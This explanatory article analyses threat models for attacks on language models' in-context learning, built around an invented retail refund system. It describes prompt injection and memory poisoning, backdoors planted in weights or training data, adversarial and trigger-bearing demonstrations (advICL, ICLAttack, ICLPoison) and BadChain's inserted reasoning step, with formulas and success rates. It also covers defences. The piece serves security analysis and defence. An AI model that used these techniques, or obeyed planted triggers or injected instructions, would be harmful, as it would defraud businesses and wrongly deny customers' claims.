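# Threat models for attacks on in-context learning: who can control a deployed system's prompt

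## How a prompt is built and who can write each part

In-context learning is a large language model's ability to pick up a task from its prompt, with no change to its weights (the numbers that training adjusts). The prompt is all the text the model receives before it answers. Tom Brown and colleagues popularised in-context learning in 2020 with OpenAI's GPT-3, and developers adopted it because they could use a few lines of text for tasks that once required a training run.

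One person rarely writes the whole prompt in a deployed product. Software assembles it from the developer's instructions, files written by other people, search results, stored records and whatever the user types. Everyone who contributes text has some influence over the answer, which creates a security risk. Researchers have published many attacks in which corrupted examples steer a model's output, but most of their papers start with those examples already in the prompt. Whether an attacker could have put them there depends on how the product builds its prompts.

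### Demonstrations and chain-of-thought prompts

A demonstration is a worked example, an input together with its answer, that shows the model the task. Suppose a shop wants a model to sort refund requests. The prompt could contain these lines:

> Mug arrived broken, reported after two days: approve
> Shirt worn for two months, no fault: refuse
> Kettle dead on first use, reported the same day:

A capable model will continue with "approve", even though nobody wrote down a rule. Practitioners call this few-shot prompting. A prompt with no demonstrations is zero-shot.

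In a chain-of-thought prompt, the demonstrations also include the reasoning between question and answer. The first line above might become: "The mug arrived broken. The customer reported it within 30 days. The policy covers damage in transit. Approve." *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes this as a change from examples of facts to examples of steps. Jason Wei and colleagues introduced the method in 2022 to help models with math word problems. Takeshi Kojima and colleagues then found that a plain instruction to think step by step could produce similar reasoning without demonstrations.

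Papers on attacks usually write the prompt as

p = [I; C; x]

where I is the instruction, x is the query the model must answer, and the semicolons mean that the software joins the pieces into one text. C is the list of k demonstrations, (x₁, y₁) to (xₖ, yₖ), each pairing an input with its answer. In a chain-of-thought prompt each pair becomes a triple (xᵢ, rᵢ, yᵢ), with rᵢ for the reasoning. Nothing in the joined text records who wrote which piece, unless the developer or the model's provider adds markers for that purpose.

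Even honest demonstrations can change a model's answers substantially, which is why an attacker would want control of C. In *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?*, Dwivedi and Soni (2026) had five models sort 200 news articles into four topics, with zero to eight demonstrations in the prompt. They scored each run by macro-averaged F1, which combines precision and recall and gives every topic equal weight. Adding one demonstration raised Llama 3.1 8B's score from 0.525 to 0.865, but adding two lowered Llama 3.3 70B's from 0.907 to 0.635. The best number of demonstrations was zero for two of the models, two for another two, and eight for GPT-4o-mini. The study used one dataset and small or older models, so its results give no general rule about how many demonstrations to use.

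### The parts of a refund prompt

The example from here on is an invented support system that a retailer uses to decide refund requests. It is close to real practice. OpenAI's *Reasoning best practices* describes a workflow in which two general-purpose models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, collect the order details and the return policy, and a reasoning model, o3-mini, then decides whether the return is valid.

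The retailer's prompt has five parts. The first is an instruction that the developer wrote. The second is a set of eight demonstrations, which came with a prompt template (reusable text with slots for the user's input) that the developer downloaded from a public site. The third is a set of relevant policy pages that a search step fetches, which is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The fourth is a set of similar past cases that a second search step retrieves from the agent's memory, its store of records from earlier interactions. The fifth is the customer's message. With R for the policy pages and M for the past cases, the formula becomes p = [I; C; R; M; x].

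| Part | Who writes it | Who else can change it | Who suffers if someone corrupts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction (I) | The retailer's developer | Colleagues, and anyone with access to the code or the deployment system | The retailer and all its customers |
| Eight demonstrations (C) | The template's author, a stranger to the retailer | The template's maintainers, the site that hosts it, the developer who copies it | The retailer if the examples are too generous, customers if they are too strict |
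| Policy pages (R) | The retailer's support or legal staff | Anyone who can edit the website or add a page to the search index | Customers whose requests bring up the altered page, and the retailer |
| Past cases (M) | The system itself, after each conversation | Earlier customers, whose words enter the record, and staff who correct entries | Later customers with similar cases, and the retailer |
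| Message (x) | The customer | Other people whose text the customer pastes or attaches | The retailer if the customer is hostile, the customer if the pasted text is |

*LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025), a systematic review of threats to such systems, lists the origin of prompt input among the design choices that matter for security. The origin matters because, as the table shows, an attack on "the prompt" could come from an employee, a stranger on a template site, a web editor, an earlier customer or the current one.

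The parts of a prompt also differ in authority. OpenAI's *Prompt engineering* gives developer messages priority over user messages and recommends putting examples in the developer message. In the refund system, the eight demonstrations therefore have the developer's authority, although a stranger wrote them. OpenAI also advises developers to keep production prompts in application code, where code review and tests apply. This limits who can alter the template after it is downloaded, but it doesn't protect against a template that was already bad when downloaded, unless a reviewer reads the examples with some suspicion.

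### Who the attacker is

A threat model describes what an attacker wants, knows and can do. Security papers call these the goal, the knowledge and the capability. In the refund system, the goal might be to get an undeserved refund, have other people's valid claims refused, or see their personal data. Knowledge varies across the prompt because the template is public but the contents of the memory are hidden. Capability covers which parts the attacker can write to, how much text they can add, and how often.

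Ruan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Handcrafted Security*, give a compact example for AI agents, systems in which a model can also take actions through software tools. They split an agent into a model and a harness, the surrounding software that builds the prompt and carries out what the model proposes. At step t the harness computes the model's context as

c_t = φ(τ_t, ρ)

where τ_t is the history of the interaction so far, and ρ is what the agent keeps between interactions: its memory and its installed skills (packages of instructions, sometimes with code, for a kind of task). Their attacker cannot alter the model or the harness. The attacker controls one input channel or one stored item, and wants an unauthorised action, disclosure or change of state. Goal and capability are therefore explicit. Knowledge gets less attention in the definition, but it reappears in the experiments,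 where one adaptive attacker rewrites a prompt after seeing the agent's response and a judge's feedback. An outsider who plants a web page and walks away would have neither.

When analyzing access, it is most useful to distinguish a user who attacks the provider from an outsider who attacks another user. The user types the message x, so a threat model can assume the user controls it. A customer who lies to the refund system, or tries to get it to ignore its policy, is this kind of attacker. Ruan and colleagues call the general case, in which the adversary controls the current task, direct prompt injection. Users may also put their own demonstrations in the message to push a model past its safety rules. *Breaking to Build* (Hill, Parla and colleagues, 2025) includes this form of jailbreaking among the direct attacks it surveys.

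However, a user who controls x does not necessarily control C. A paper in which the "user" rewrites the developer's eight demonstrations implicitly assumes a different attacker, and it should explain how that user gained access to the template.

The outsider is in a weaker position, because the user's request is honest and the attacker's text has to arrive through something the system reads. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker places instructions in content such as a web page, an email or a tool result. Hill and colleagues distinguish passive versions, where the attacker leaves the text in public for a system to fetch, from active ones, where the attacker sends it, for instance by email to someone whose assistant will process the inbox. Attacks with poisoned documents and memories also depend on getting text into something the system reads, even when that text contains false facts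 or false examples and no instructions.

The channel alone is not enough to identify the attacker. *Breaking the Prompt Wall (I)* (Chang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates three routes into ChatGPT's prompt: the user's own input, web pages that its search function retrieves, and the hidden instructions of a custom agent that one person publishes for others to use. The paper counts an uploaded file as direct injection because it comes in through the user interface. But in its scenario, the user is an honest reviewer who uploads an academic manuscript containing hostile text, and the manuscript's authors are outsiders who want a good review. A refund customer who forwards a seller's email is in the same position as the reviewer.

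Memory makes the division even less clear. A customer's message is part of x today, but the system may store it and retrieve it next month as a past case. The same text can then be used to attack the retailer first and another customer later. A threat model for the second attack must also explain how the system stores and retrieves the text.

It also matters who the users are. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed practitioners with agents in production or pilot use. Internal employees made up 52% of the primary users and external customers 40%. Employees can attack the retailer too, but it knows their names and can dismiss them. In interviews, teams said they deploy internally first partly for security.

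### From write access to effect

An attack through stored text has to get past three points. The attacker needs write access, the ability to add or change text in a source from which the system builds prompts. The system then has to choose that text for the prompt in question, a step called selection. Finally, the text has to produce the result the attacker wanted. In symbols:

P(success) = P(write access) × P(selection | write access) × P(effect | selection)

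The vertical bar means "given that". The formula follows from the order of events, since the attacker's text can have an effect only if it is in the prompt, and can be in the prompt only if the attacker wrote it somewhere. It does not assume that the three events are independent.

Take an outsider who wants to alter one of the retailer's policy pages so that the system refuses valid claims. All of the following numbers are invented. Say there is a 2% chance over a year that this outsider gains the ability to edit the page, a 30% chance that the search step picks the page for a given customer's request, and a 95% chance that the model then refuses the claim. The product is

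0.02 × 0.30 × 0.95 = 0.0057

or a little under 0.6%. A researcher who pastes the altered page into the prompt by hand sets the first two factors to 1 and reports an attack success rate of 95%. Both figures can be correct. They answer different questions, and only the smaller one is about the retailer's exposure.

In this example, the outsider either gets write access during the year or doesn't, while selection happens separately for each request. If the outsider never gets in, no request goes wrong, so the chance of any harm stays below 2% however many customers write in. If the outsider does get in, 28.5% of the relevant requests go wrong (0.30 × 0.95). The average of 0.57% therefore describes a rare event with many victims, and a retailer might reasonably worry about it more than they would from the average alone.

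The eight demonstrations go into every prompt, so selection is certain once the template is corrupt. With the same invented figures for access and effect, the product rises to 1.9%. The hostile customer writes x directly, so access and selection both equal 1, and the probability of success for each attempt is the measured effect. An experiment with direct access to the prompt is therefore a fair test of jailbreaking but only a partial test of most other attacks.

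Published success rates often cover different stages of an attack. Ruan and colleagues report that, with their own defence running, indirect injection succeeded in 1.0% of static tests and memory poisoning in 6.7%. Under their definitions, the agent always reads the hostile content in the indirect injection test, so the 1.0% measures effect alone. The memory test starts with a contaminated memory, but the agent still has to retrieve the entry and act on it, so the 6.7% covers both selection and effect. They state that the test excludes planting the memory. Neither rate includes write access, and because the two cover different stages, they can't be compared directly as risks.

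"Effect" also needs a definition. In the refund system, it could mean that the model writes "approve" or that money leaves the account. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, its current guide for developers using Claude models, advises that a person approve each call to any tool that can move money, and warns that its recommended prompt text on payments guides the model but doesn't enforce anything. If a person must approve each refund, a corrupted prompt produces a bad recommendation, and money is lost only if the person accepts it.

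### Which stored text steers products now

The eight demonstrations in the refund system may look old-fashioned at the end of 2026, when leading models reason at length without being shown how. Evidence on how many products still use hand-written examples is patchy. The best count is in *From Prompts to Templates* (Mao, He and Chen, 2025), which found examples in 19.9% of 2,163 templates from open-source applications. The templates date from January 2024, so most of them lacked demonstrations even before reasoning models were in general use. A language model labelled the templates, with a precision of 86% for individual components when people checked a sample.

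Most teams still write their prompts by hand. In a study by Pan and colleagues that ran from April to November 2025 and combined interviews with a survey, 79% of teams with deployed agents relied on manual prompt construction, and 70% used off-the-shelf models without tuning the weights. These figures don't measure few-shot use, because a hand-written prompt may not contain a demonstration.

Model providers' advice has shifted toward using fewer examples in prompts. Anthropic's older *Multishot prompting* page recommended three to five examples and said more would improve performance. OpenAI's guidance for its o3 and o4-mini reasoning models recommends trying a prompt without examples first, and avoiding chain-of-thought prompts because the models reason internally. The programmer Simon Willison found this surprising and still ranked examples above every other prompting tip. OpenAI's *Using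 GPT-5.6* advises developers to keep examples when they encode a product requirement or correct a measured gap. In a sample of the company's internal coding tests, leaner system prompts raised scores by roughly 10–15% and used 41–66% fewer tokens. Those prompts also had repeated instructions removed and tool descriptions simplified, so the gains can't be attributed to removing examples alone.

Anthropic has kept more of the older advice. Its current guide describes examples as one of the most reliable ways to steer format, tone and structure. It recommends manual chain-of-thought prompting as a fallback when the model's built-in thinking is off, but also says that worked examples in the prompt shape how Claude thinks through similar problems. If so, a demonstration that includes reasoning still has some influence on a reasoning model.

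*Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) compared prompts with and without reasoning examples and found that, in recent strong models, the examples mainly aligned the output format and did not improve the reasoning. The models tended to ignore the examples' content. If that holds generally, poisoned reasoning examples should affect strong models less than weaker ones that learn from them. But an example that fails to raise accuracy in mathematics could still change a decision about a refund, where the right answer depends on a shop's own conventions. Anthropic's *Best practices for prompt engineering* also warns that its newer models pay very close attention to the details of examples, though vendor advice is weaker evidence than an experiment. The finding and the warning are hard to reconcile without a test on tasks like the refund decision.

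Other stored text now serves many of the purposes that demonstrations used to serve, and some that they never did. Mao and colleagues found that 50.9% of the 2024 templates had slots for documents, code or similar material, more than twice the share with examples, and 19.5% had slots for background such as chat history. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) lists what now counts as context for a model: prompt templates, context files, descriptions of tools and skills, and the retrieval mechanisms that bring in outside data. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* reports that GPT-6 Astra, part of the company's newest family of models, can be more sensitive than earlier models to instructions in skills and in files such as AGENTS.md, which tells coding agents how to work in a project. It strongly recommends that developers audit every such file the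 model can reach.

A developer rebuilding the refund system today might well replace the eight demonstrations with a returns skill, but would probably keep the past cases. Each case pairs a customer's request with the system's decision, (xᵢ, yᵢ), so the model can learn from it exactly as it would from a demonstration. But customers wrote the requests, and a search step chose the cases without a developer reviewing the choice.

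## Attacks that poison classification examples

In 2023 and 2024, researchers developed several attacks on in-context learning and tested most of them on classification tasks, where the attacker wants the model to give a wrong label. Researchers often used four public datasets: SST-2 (sentences from film reviews, positive or negative), OLID (posts, offensive or not), AG News (news stories, four topics) and DBpedia (encyclopedia entries, 14 categories). The refund decision is also a classification task, with the labels "approve" and "refuse".

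The papers report similar success rates, often above 90%, but assume very different attackers. One attacker trains the model, another edits the demonstrations after seeing the query, and a third alters part of a dataset without knowing which model will use it.

### A backdoor in the model itself

*Backdoor Attacks for In-Context Learning with Language Models* (Kandpal, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) considers a dishonest company that supplies a language model. The company plants a backdoor in the model, behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, such as a particular word. Customers then write their own prompts with honest demonstrations. The company doesn't know those prompts in advance, so the backdoor has to work with any reasonable one.

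Write θ for the original weights, θ̂ for the altered ones, and F(x) for the label a model gives to text x inside a customer's prompt. If t(x) is the same text with the trigger added and y_T is the label the attacker wants, the main requirement is

P[F_θ̂(t(x)) = y_T] ≈ 1

for every reasonable prompt. The altered model must also be at least as accurate as the original on texts without the trigger, and at least as good at other tasks. Otherwise customers might notice a fault or choose another supplier.

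To meet these requirements, the attacker fine-tunes the model, which means training a finished model further. The training data mixes ordinary examples with triggered examples labeled y_T, and the training penalizes large changes from the weights' original values. Kandpal and colleagues did this to three models with 1.3 to 6 billion parameters. They measured attack success as the share of triggered texts from other classes that the model put in the target class. In GPT-J, the largest model, the backdoor succeeded on essentially all film reviews and 81% of DBpedia entries. The success rate on DBpedia was only 2% in the smallest model.

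GPT-J's backdoor for film reviews also worked more than 90% of the time with each of 12 prompt wordings that the attacker had not used in training. But the model's German–English translation score fell from 28.5 to 11.8 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations, so a customer who used the model for translation would probably have noticed the drop.

The prompt wordings that gave the highest accuracy also tended to give the backdoor its highest success rate, so customers could make the problem worse by improving their prompts. A customer who had the weights could remove the backdoor with as few as 500 steps of further training on ordinary text. A customer who could only send prompts to a hosted model could not do this, and Kandpal and colleagues found no reliable defence that used the prompt alone. Putting the trigger into correctly labelled demonstrations lowered the backdoor's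 success rate, but a customer would need to know the trigger to do that.

This attacker has to influence the model's weights but never touches the prompt, so reading the retailer's eight demonstrations would not reveal the attack. In 2023, influencing the weights seemed to require working at the supplier or republishing an altered version of a popular model. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) suggests that an outsider might be able to do it through the training data. About 250 poisoned documents compromised models of every size tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, even though the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest.

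### Small changes to a fixed set of demonstrations

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Demonstration Attacks on Large Language Models*, left the weights and the query alone and changed only the demonstrations. Their method, advICL, ranks the words in the demonstrations by their influence on the answer. It then tries small edits to the influential words: inserting, deleting or swapping characters, or swapping in another word. It keeps the edit that most reduces the probability of the correct label, and repeats until the model gives a wrong answer or the search runs out of attempts. In symbols, it looks for edits δ that minimise

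P(y | [I; C_δ; x])

where C_δ contains the edited examples (x₁ + δ₁, y₁) to (xₖ + δₖ, yₖ) and y is the query's correct label. The examples keep their correct labels. A similarity threshold stops any one of them from drifting too far from its original meaning.

The edits can look like typing errors. In one case, LLaMA-7B correctly classified an entry about a footballer as "athlete" with 89% probability. After a few edits to the demonstrations, including changing "River" to "Rievr" in an entry about a Romanian river, the model classified the same footballer entry as "artist".

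Wang and colleagues defined attack success as the share of previously correct answers that became wrong. With eight demonstrations from DBpedia, LLaMA-7B's accuracy fell from 77.8% to 1.8%, a success rate of 97.72%. With one demonstration, the rate was 59.39%. Adding demonstrations is usually advised to improve accuracy, but it also gave the attacker more text to edit. Film reviews were harder to attack, with a success rate of only 56.42% for eight demonstrations.

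This attacker has to know the query and its correct answer, because both x and y appear in the formula. The search also uses the model's next-word probabilities, which a finished product rarely shows to outsiders. To attack the refund system this way, someone would have to read each customer's message, work out the right decision, and edit the eight demonstrations to suit, all before the model received the prompt.

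Wang and colleagues recognised the problem and built a transferable version of the attack. It searches for edits to the demonstrations that work on 15 sample texts at once, then uses the edited demonstrations on other texts. On DBpedia with eight demonstrations, average accuracy fell from 78.55% to 21.74%, a relative drop of 72.32%. The relative drop was 40.95% for film reviews and 9.66% for RTE, which tests whether one sentence follows from another. These results are more relevant than the 97.72% figure when an attacker corrupts a template in advance, because the attacker can't see future queries.

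Qiang, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Hijacking Large Language Models via Adversarial In-Context Learning*, also aimed at unseen queries, but they wanted one particular label every time. Their attack adds one or two tokens (words or fragments of words) to the end of each demonstration. With C′ for the altered demonstrations and y_T for the label the attacker wants, it minimises

−log P(y_T | [I; C′; x])

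over a few sample queries. Trying every possible token would take too long, so the method uses the model's gradients, which estimate how a small change in the input would affect the result. The gradients produce a shortlist for each position. The attacker then runs the model with each candidate and keeps the best.

Two sample queries were enough to optimise the demonstrations for film reviews (SST-2), and four were enough for news stories (AG News). The researchers then tested the demonstrations on 1,000 other queries and measured how often the model gave the target label, as a share of the queries it had answered correctly with clean demonstrations. With four demonstrations, LLaMA-7B reached 100% on SST-2 and 82.8% on AG News. Some of the other scores mean little, because random tokens, used as a control, did almost as well. On the small model GPT2-XL with two demonstrations, random tokens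 scored 94.5% on SST-2 and optimised ones scored 99.4%. On LLaMA-7B, the same comparison was 28.0% against 97.7%, so optimisation made a large difference there.

The paper's versions differ on who would carry out this attack. The 2023 version attributed it to "adversarial users". In a later expansion, the attacker added tokens to demonstrations that the system supplied. The May 2025 version describes a "model publisher" with access to the model's loss (the quantity being minimised) and its gradients. The newest description fits best, because the method needed gradients from the start and the user of a hosted product doesn't have them.

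A publisher still needs to get the altered demonstrations into customers' prompts, perhaps by releasing a recommended prompt with the model. Someone who controls the model could instead plant a backdoor by fine-tuning, as Kandpal and colleagues did, and would then not need to influence the prompt. Corrupting the demonstrations makes more sense if customers inspect or retrain the weights but copy the recommended prompt without reading it.

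### Triggers in correctly labelled examples

In *Universal Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, Zhao, Jia and colleagues (2024) put a backdoor in the demonstrations so that the system would behave normally until the trigger appeared. This makes the attack harder to notice than one that ruins every answer. Their method, ICLAttack, has two forms and needs no training or search for effective edits.

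In the first form, the attacker puts the trigger into some of the examples that already have the label the attacker wants. In the refund system, several deserving requests with the decision "approve" might all end with the same harmless sentence about the weather. Each decision is correct, so a reviewer who checks the labels finds nothing wrong. But the model can learn to associate the sentence with approval. A customer who knows this could add the sentence to a claim that the shop should refuse.

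The second form uses the wording around the examples as the trigger. For example, most demonstrations might introduce the answer with "Decision:", while some of the approved ones use "The decision on this request is". The attacker also puts the second wording around the new customer's message. The customer's own words stay the same, which Zhao and colleagues present as an advantage in secrecy and realism. But the attacker must control the template text around the query as well as the demonstrations.

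The main tests used about ten to twelve demonstrations, four to six of which carried the trigger. Zhao and colleagues defined attack success as the share of test texts from other classes that the model gave the target label when the trigger was present. Attack success averaged 95.0% across three datasets on OPT, a family of open models from Meta. On OPT-13B, the format attack succeeded on every eligible film review. Clean accuracy, measured on inputs without the trigger, fell from 92.04% before the attack to 90.17% with the attack in place. Much larger models were also vulnerable, with the two forms succeeding 86.58% and 80.76% of the time on Falcon-180B.

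When the query contained the trigger but the demonstrations were clean, the attack succeeded at most 2.64% of the time on the three OPT models in that test, which supports the claim that the demonstrations cause the effect. The attack also depends on the trigger's position. OPT-6.7B gave the target label 99.78% of the time when the trigger sentence came at the end of the examples and the query, 36.19% when it came at the beginning, and 19.80% when its position was random. A customer attacking the refund system would therefore want to end the message with the trigger, and an automatic email signature after it might make the attack fail.

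The results for the format attack also imply that an attacker who wants a hidden backdoor needs continuing control of the software. Across five OPT models on film reviews, the attack had an average success rate of 96.03% and an average clean accuracy of 90.67%. Both figures can't hold for the same wording around the query, because if 96% of positive reviews were classified as negative, accuracy on a roughly even mix of reviews would be close to 50%. The clean accuracy must come from prompts with the ordinary wording, so the attacker has to choose the wording separately for each query to keep the backdoor hidden. An attacker who can alter the template only once will affect nearly everybody, and the retailer will soon see that it is approving almost every claim.

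For the first form of the attack, Zhao and colleagues explicitly assume that the attacker can access the "entire model deployment process", including the construction of the demonstrations, while users can only submit queries. They justify this with the example of a third-party spam filter whose operator, or an insider at the operator, corrupts the demonstrations. A spammer who knows the trigger could then get messages through.

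The example is coherent, but an insider with that much access could also change the code to let certain senders through. Poisoned demonstrations would be more attractive if code changes received careful review and prompt text did not, or if the insider wanted the fault to look like the model's mistake. An attacker who can edit only the template is more interesting, and the first form would suit them if they or an accomplice could also write the query. The experiments support this threat model as well as the paper's, since the model receives the same prompt in either case.

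Zhao and colleagues also report a 92.67% success rate on GPT-4 in a task of summarising short Chinese texts. For that test, they changed the example answers and added biased instructions. The result shows that someone who can rewrite most of the prompt can steer GPT-4, but it isn't evidence that correctly labelled examples would have been enough.

### Poisoning a pool of examples

Some applications keep a dataset of labelled examples and draw a few as demonstrations for each prompt. *Data Poisoning for In-context Learning* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2024) presents ICLPoison, an attack on these applications. The attacker can alter part of the dataset but doesn't know which model the application uses, what the queries will be, how many examples each prompt contains or what template surrounds them. The attacker aims to lower accuracy in general and uses no trigger or target label.

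An attacker without access to the victim's model works on a surrogate, an open model used in its place. A language model processes text in layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers called a hidden state. Earlier research found that the hidden states at the end of the demonstrations represent the task the model has inferred from them. ICLPoison edits an example to push those states as far as possible from their original values.

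Let hₗ(x) be the hidden state at layer l when the prompt contains example x, and let δ(x) be the edited example. The attack first scales each state to length 1, so that layers with large numbers don't dominate, and measures the distance between the two:

dₗ = ‖ hₗ(x)/‖hₗ(x)‖ − hₗ(δ(x))/‖hₗ(δ(x))‖ ‖

It then chooses the edit that maximises the smallest of these distances,

max over δ of (min over l of dₗ)

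so that every layer has to change. In a preliminary test, random noise in all layers had damaged accuracy more than noise in only one. The edits themselves are small: up to five synonyms, five changed characters or five added tokens for each example. The labels stay as they were.

Synonym edits to the whole dataset cut Llama2-7B's accuracy on film reviews from 88.6% to 18.5% when the researchers used it as both surrogate and victim. Guessing between two labels would give about 50%, so the model must have consistently chosen the wrong label or often produced something that wasn't a label. The difference matters because software can reject an invalid answer but will usually accept a wrong label.

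The same poisoned examples did less damage to GPT-4. He and colleagues put the loss at about 10%, which their figures show is in percentage points. With synonym edits, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.1% to 81.5% on film reviews and from 90.4% to 83.2% on news stories. Replacing the labels with random ones lowered accuracy on film reviews only to 92.5%, so the synonym edits did more harm than random labels. GPT-4 still classified about four in five reviews correctly, so the attacker was far from controlling its answers.

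Most applications would expose only part of their data to an attacker. When He and colleagues poisoned 10% of the film review examples in a test on Llama2-7B, accuracy fell by more than 7 points, and at 20% it fell by 15. These tests account for selection, because each prompt drew five examples at random. At 10%, the chance that at least one of the five is poisoned is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. Choosing examples by their similarity to the query could raise or lower that chance, depending on how closely the attacker's examples resemble the query.

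He and colleagues also had GPT-4 paraphrase the poisoned examples before use. This raised accuracy on film reviews from 20.4% to 80.2% against added tokens. Accuracy reached only 52.1% against synonym substitutions, probably because a paraphrase preserves the meaning of the substituted words too.

### Clean demonstrations as a defence

A developer who can't tell which examples are bad might try to outnumber them. In the defence that Qiang and colleagues propose, the developer adds an equal number of clean examples, C̃, chosen at random from the training data. In their notation the prompt becomes

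p̃ = [I; C′; C̃; x]

The developer needs no access to the model's weights, but the results depended heavily on the order of the demonstrations. In the May 2025 version, the recovery rate ranged from 40.3% to 86.3% when the clean demonstrations came first and from 0% to 63% when they came last, so a developer who put them last might get no benefit.

Zhao and colleagues found the same idea less effective against ICLAttack. Across five OPT models, extra clean examples reduced the average attack success rate from 94.25% to 83.67% for the example-based form and from 96.03% to 91.77% for the format-based form. The effect varied widely by model. The example-based form's success rate fell from 85.15% to 52.81% on OPT-30B but rose slightly on OPT-13B.

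Ren, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *ICLShield*, offer a theory of why clean examples should help. They assume that a model given poisoned demonstrations infers two patterns at once, the real task θ₁ and the backdoor θ₂. Let r be the probability of the task divided by the probability of the backdoor, given the demonstrations. They derive an upper limit on attack success:

P(success) ≤ 1 / (1 + r)

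With m poisoned and n clean examples, r is proportional to a × bᵐ × cⁿ, where a reflects how plausible the two patterns were beforehand, and b and c measure how much better the task fits a poisoned and a clean example, respectively, than the backdoor does. The task fits a clean example at least as well as the backdoor does, so c is at least 1, and adding clean examples can lower the limit but not raise it.

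In a hypothetical case, an r of 1/19 allows a success rate of up to 95%. If each clean example doubled r, eight of them would raise it to 256/19, or about 13.5, and the limit would fall to about 7%. If c were only slightly above 1, the same eight examples would barely lower the limit. The ICLShield defence therefore selects its clean examples. Half are similar to the suspect demonstrations, and half are ones that the model already labels correctly with high confidence. Ren and colleagues report an average improvement of 26.02% over earlier defences.

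Because multiplication gives the same product in any order, the theory's formula predicts that the position of the clean examples won't matter, but Qiang and colleagues found that it did. The trigger's position also had a large effect in ICLAttack. The formula is better for explaining why clean examples often help than for calculating how many a developer needs.

In practice, a retailer with eight trusted demonstrations could use only those and delete the suspect ones. Mixing the two sets makes sense only if the retailer can't remove the originals, perhaps because another company's service inserts them, or if it routinely adds clean examples without suspecting an attack.

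### What these attackers need

No study appears to have run these classification attacks on the leading models of 2025 or 2026. Ren and colleagues ran the most recent broad test, which covered ICLAttack and BadChain, a related attack on chain-of-thought prompts, on 11 open models as well as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The newest model in the gradient-guided work is Llama 3.1 8B, from 2024. The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) still bases its account of the threat on ICLAttack and on ICLPoison's result with GPT-4.

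Newer models appear in studies of different attacks. *Involuntary In-Context Learning* (2026) found that few-shot examples rarely or never bypassed the safety training of recent GPT-5 models, but in that attack the user writes the whole prompt. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) includes GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but the poisoned text enters through an agent's memory.

The older results don't settle how vulnerable current models are. ICLPoison did much less damage to GPT-4 than to Llama2-7B, and Qiang and colleagues found a larger OPT model harder to hijack than a smaller one. But ICLAttack still had a success rate above 80% on a model with 180 billion parameters. One plausible explanation, which would need a new experiment to test, is that capable models ignore typing errors and stray tokens but are still good at picking up a consistent pattern in the examples, which ICLAttack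 provides.

Of the three factors in an attack's success, these experiments measure effect and assume write access. Most also guarantee that the poisoned examples are selected. ICLPoison's partial poisoning does not, but it still assumes that the attacker controls a share of the data. *Thought-Transfer* (2026) makes a similar criticism of attacks on reasoning models through demonstrations, noting that they all require someone to intercept inputs, control system prompts or inject demonstrations while the model is in use.

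The table below sets out the access that each attack presupposes, which varies a great deal from one method to the next.

| Attack | What the attacker must write | What the attacker must read | What the attacker must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor in the weights | The model's weights, and a trigger in the query | The original weights, in order to fine-tune them | The task, but not the customer's prompt |
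| advICL | The demonstrations, again for each query | The model's probabilities for each label | The query and its correct label |
| Transferable advICL | The demonstrations, once | The model's probabilities for each label | Sample queries from the same task, with correct labels |
| Gradient-guided suffixes | The demonstrations, once | The model's loss and gradients | A few sample queries from the same task |
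| ICLAttack, trigger in the examples | The demonstrations, and a trigger in the query | The existing demonstrations, unless the attacker supplies new ones | The labels, and where the trigger will fall in the prompt |
| ICLAttack, trigger in the format | The demonstrations, and the wording around the query | The existing template, unless the attacker supplies a new one | The labels, and which queries to target if the backdoor is to stay hidden |
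| ICLPoison | Part of the dataset that supplies the demonstrations | The hidden states of a surrogate model | The task, but not the victim's model, template or queries |

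## BadChain and poisoned reasoning examples

The attacks on classification teach a model to connect a trigger with a label. They work poorly when the model has to calculate or reason, because its usual steps still lead to the right answer. *BadChain* (Xiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) gets around this by poisoning the reasoning in chain-of-thought prompts. The poisoned demonstrations solve each problem correctly, then add one more step that changes the answer. The attack is useful for studying access because the attacker has to write to both the demonstrations and the victim's question.

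### How the extra step works

BadChain turns some of a prompt's chain-of-thought triples (xᵢ, rᵢ, yᵢ) into

([xᵢ; t], [rᵢ; r*], ỹᵢ)

where t is the trigger, r* is the inserted step, and ỹᵢ is the wrong answer that follows from it. The correct reasoning rᵢ stays in place. The attacker also adds the trigger to the victim's question, so the model receives

p = [I; C′; x; t]

with C′ for the mixture of poisoned and honest demonstrations.

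In one of the paper's demonstrations, Leah has 32 chocolates, her sister has 42, and they eat 35. The correct reasoning is 32 + 42 = 74, then 74 − 35 = 39. The poisoned version adds a phrase of rare words after the question. Its reasoning reaches 39 as before, then repeats the phrase, multiplies 39 by an arbitrary factor of 2.1, and gives 81.9 as the answer. When a new question ends with the same phrase, the model tends to solve the problem, multiply the result by 2.1, and report the product.

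Xiang and colleagues wanted triggers as unrelated to the question as possible. They used either an emoticon or a rare phrase suggested by a language model. The phrase has the advantage that a spelling check won't remove it. The attacker doesn't need the model's weights, gradients or probabilities. Xiang and colleagues needed only twenty sample questions to decide how many demonstrations to poison and where to put the trigger.

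To find out why the extra step matters, the researchers asked GPT-4 to explain the odd phrase in the prompt. With BadChain's demonstrations, GPT-4 usually described it as a signal to multiply the result by 2.1. When the demonstrations had the phrase and a wrong answer but no extra step, it said the phrase seemed to play no significant role. The inserted step gives the model a rule to copy, and without it the wrong answer looks like a mistake.

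### What the success rates measure

The main experiments tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Google's PaLM2 and the 70-billion-parameter Llama2 on six benchmarks. On the three sets of mathematics problems (GSM8K, MATH and ASDiv), the attacker wanted the model to multiply the answer by 2.1. On CSQA, which has multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, the attacker wanted it to choose the option one letter after the answer. The other two attacks reversed the answer to StrategyQA's yes-or-no questions, which take several steps, and the order of the letters in Letter, which asks for the last letters of a list of words.

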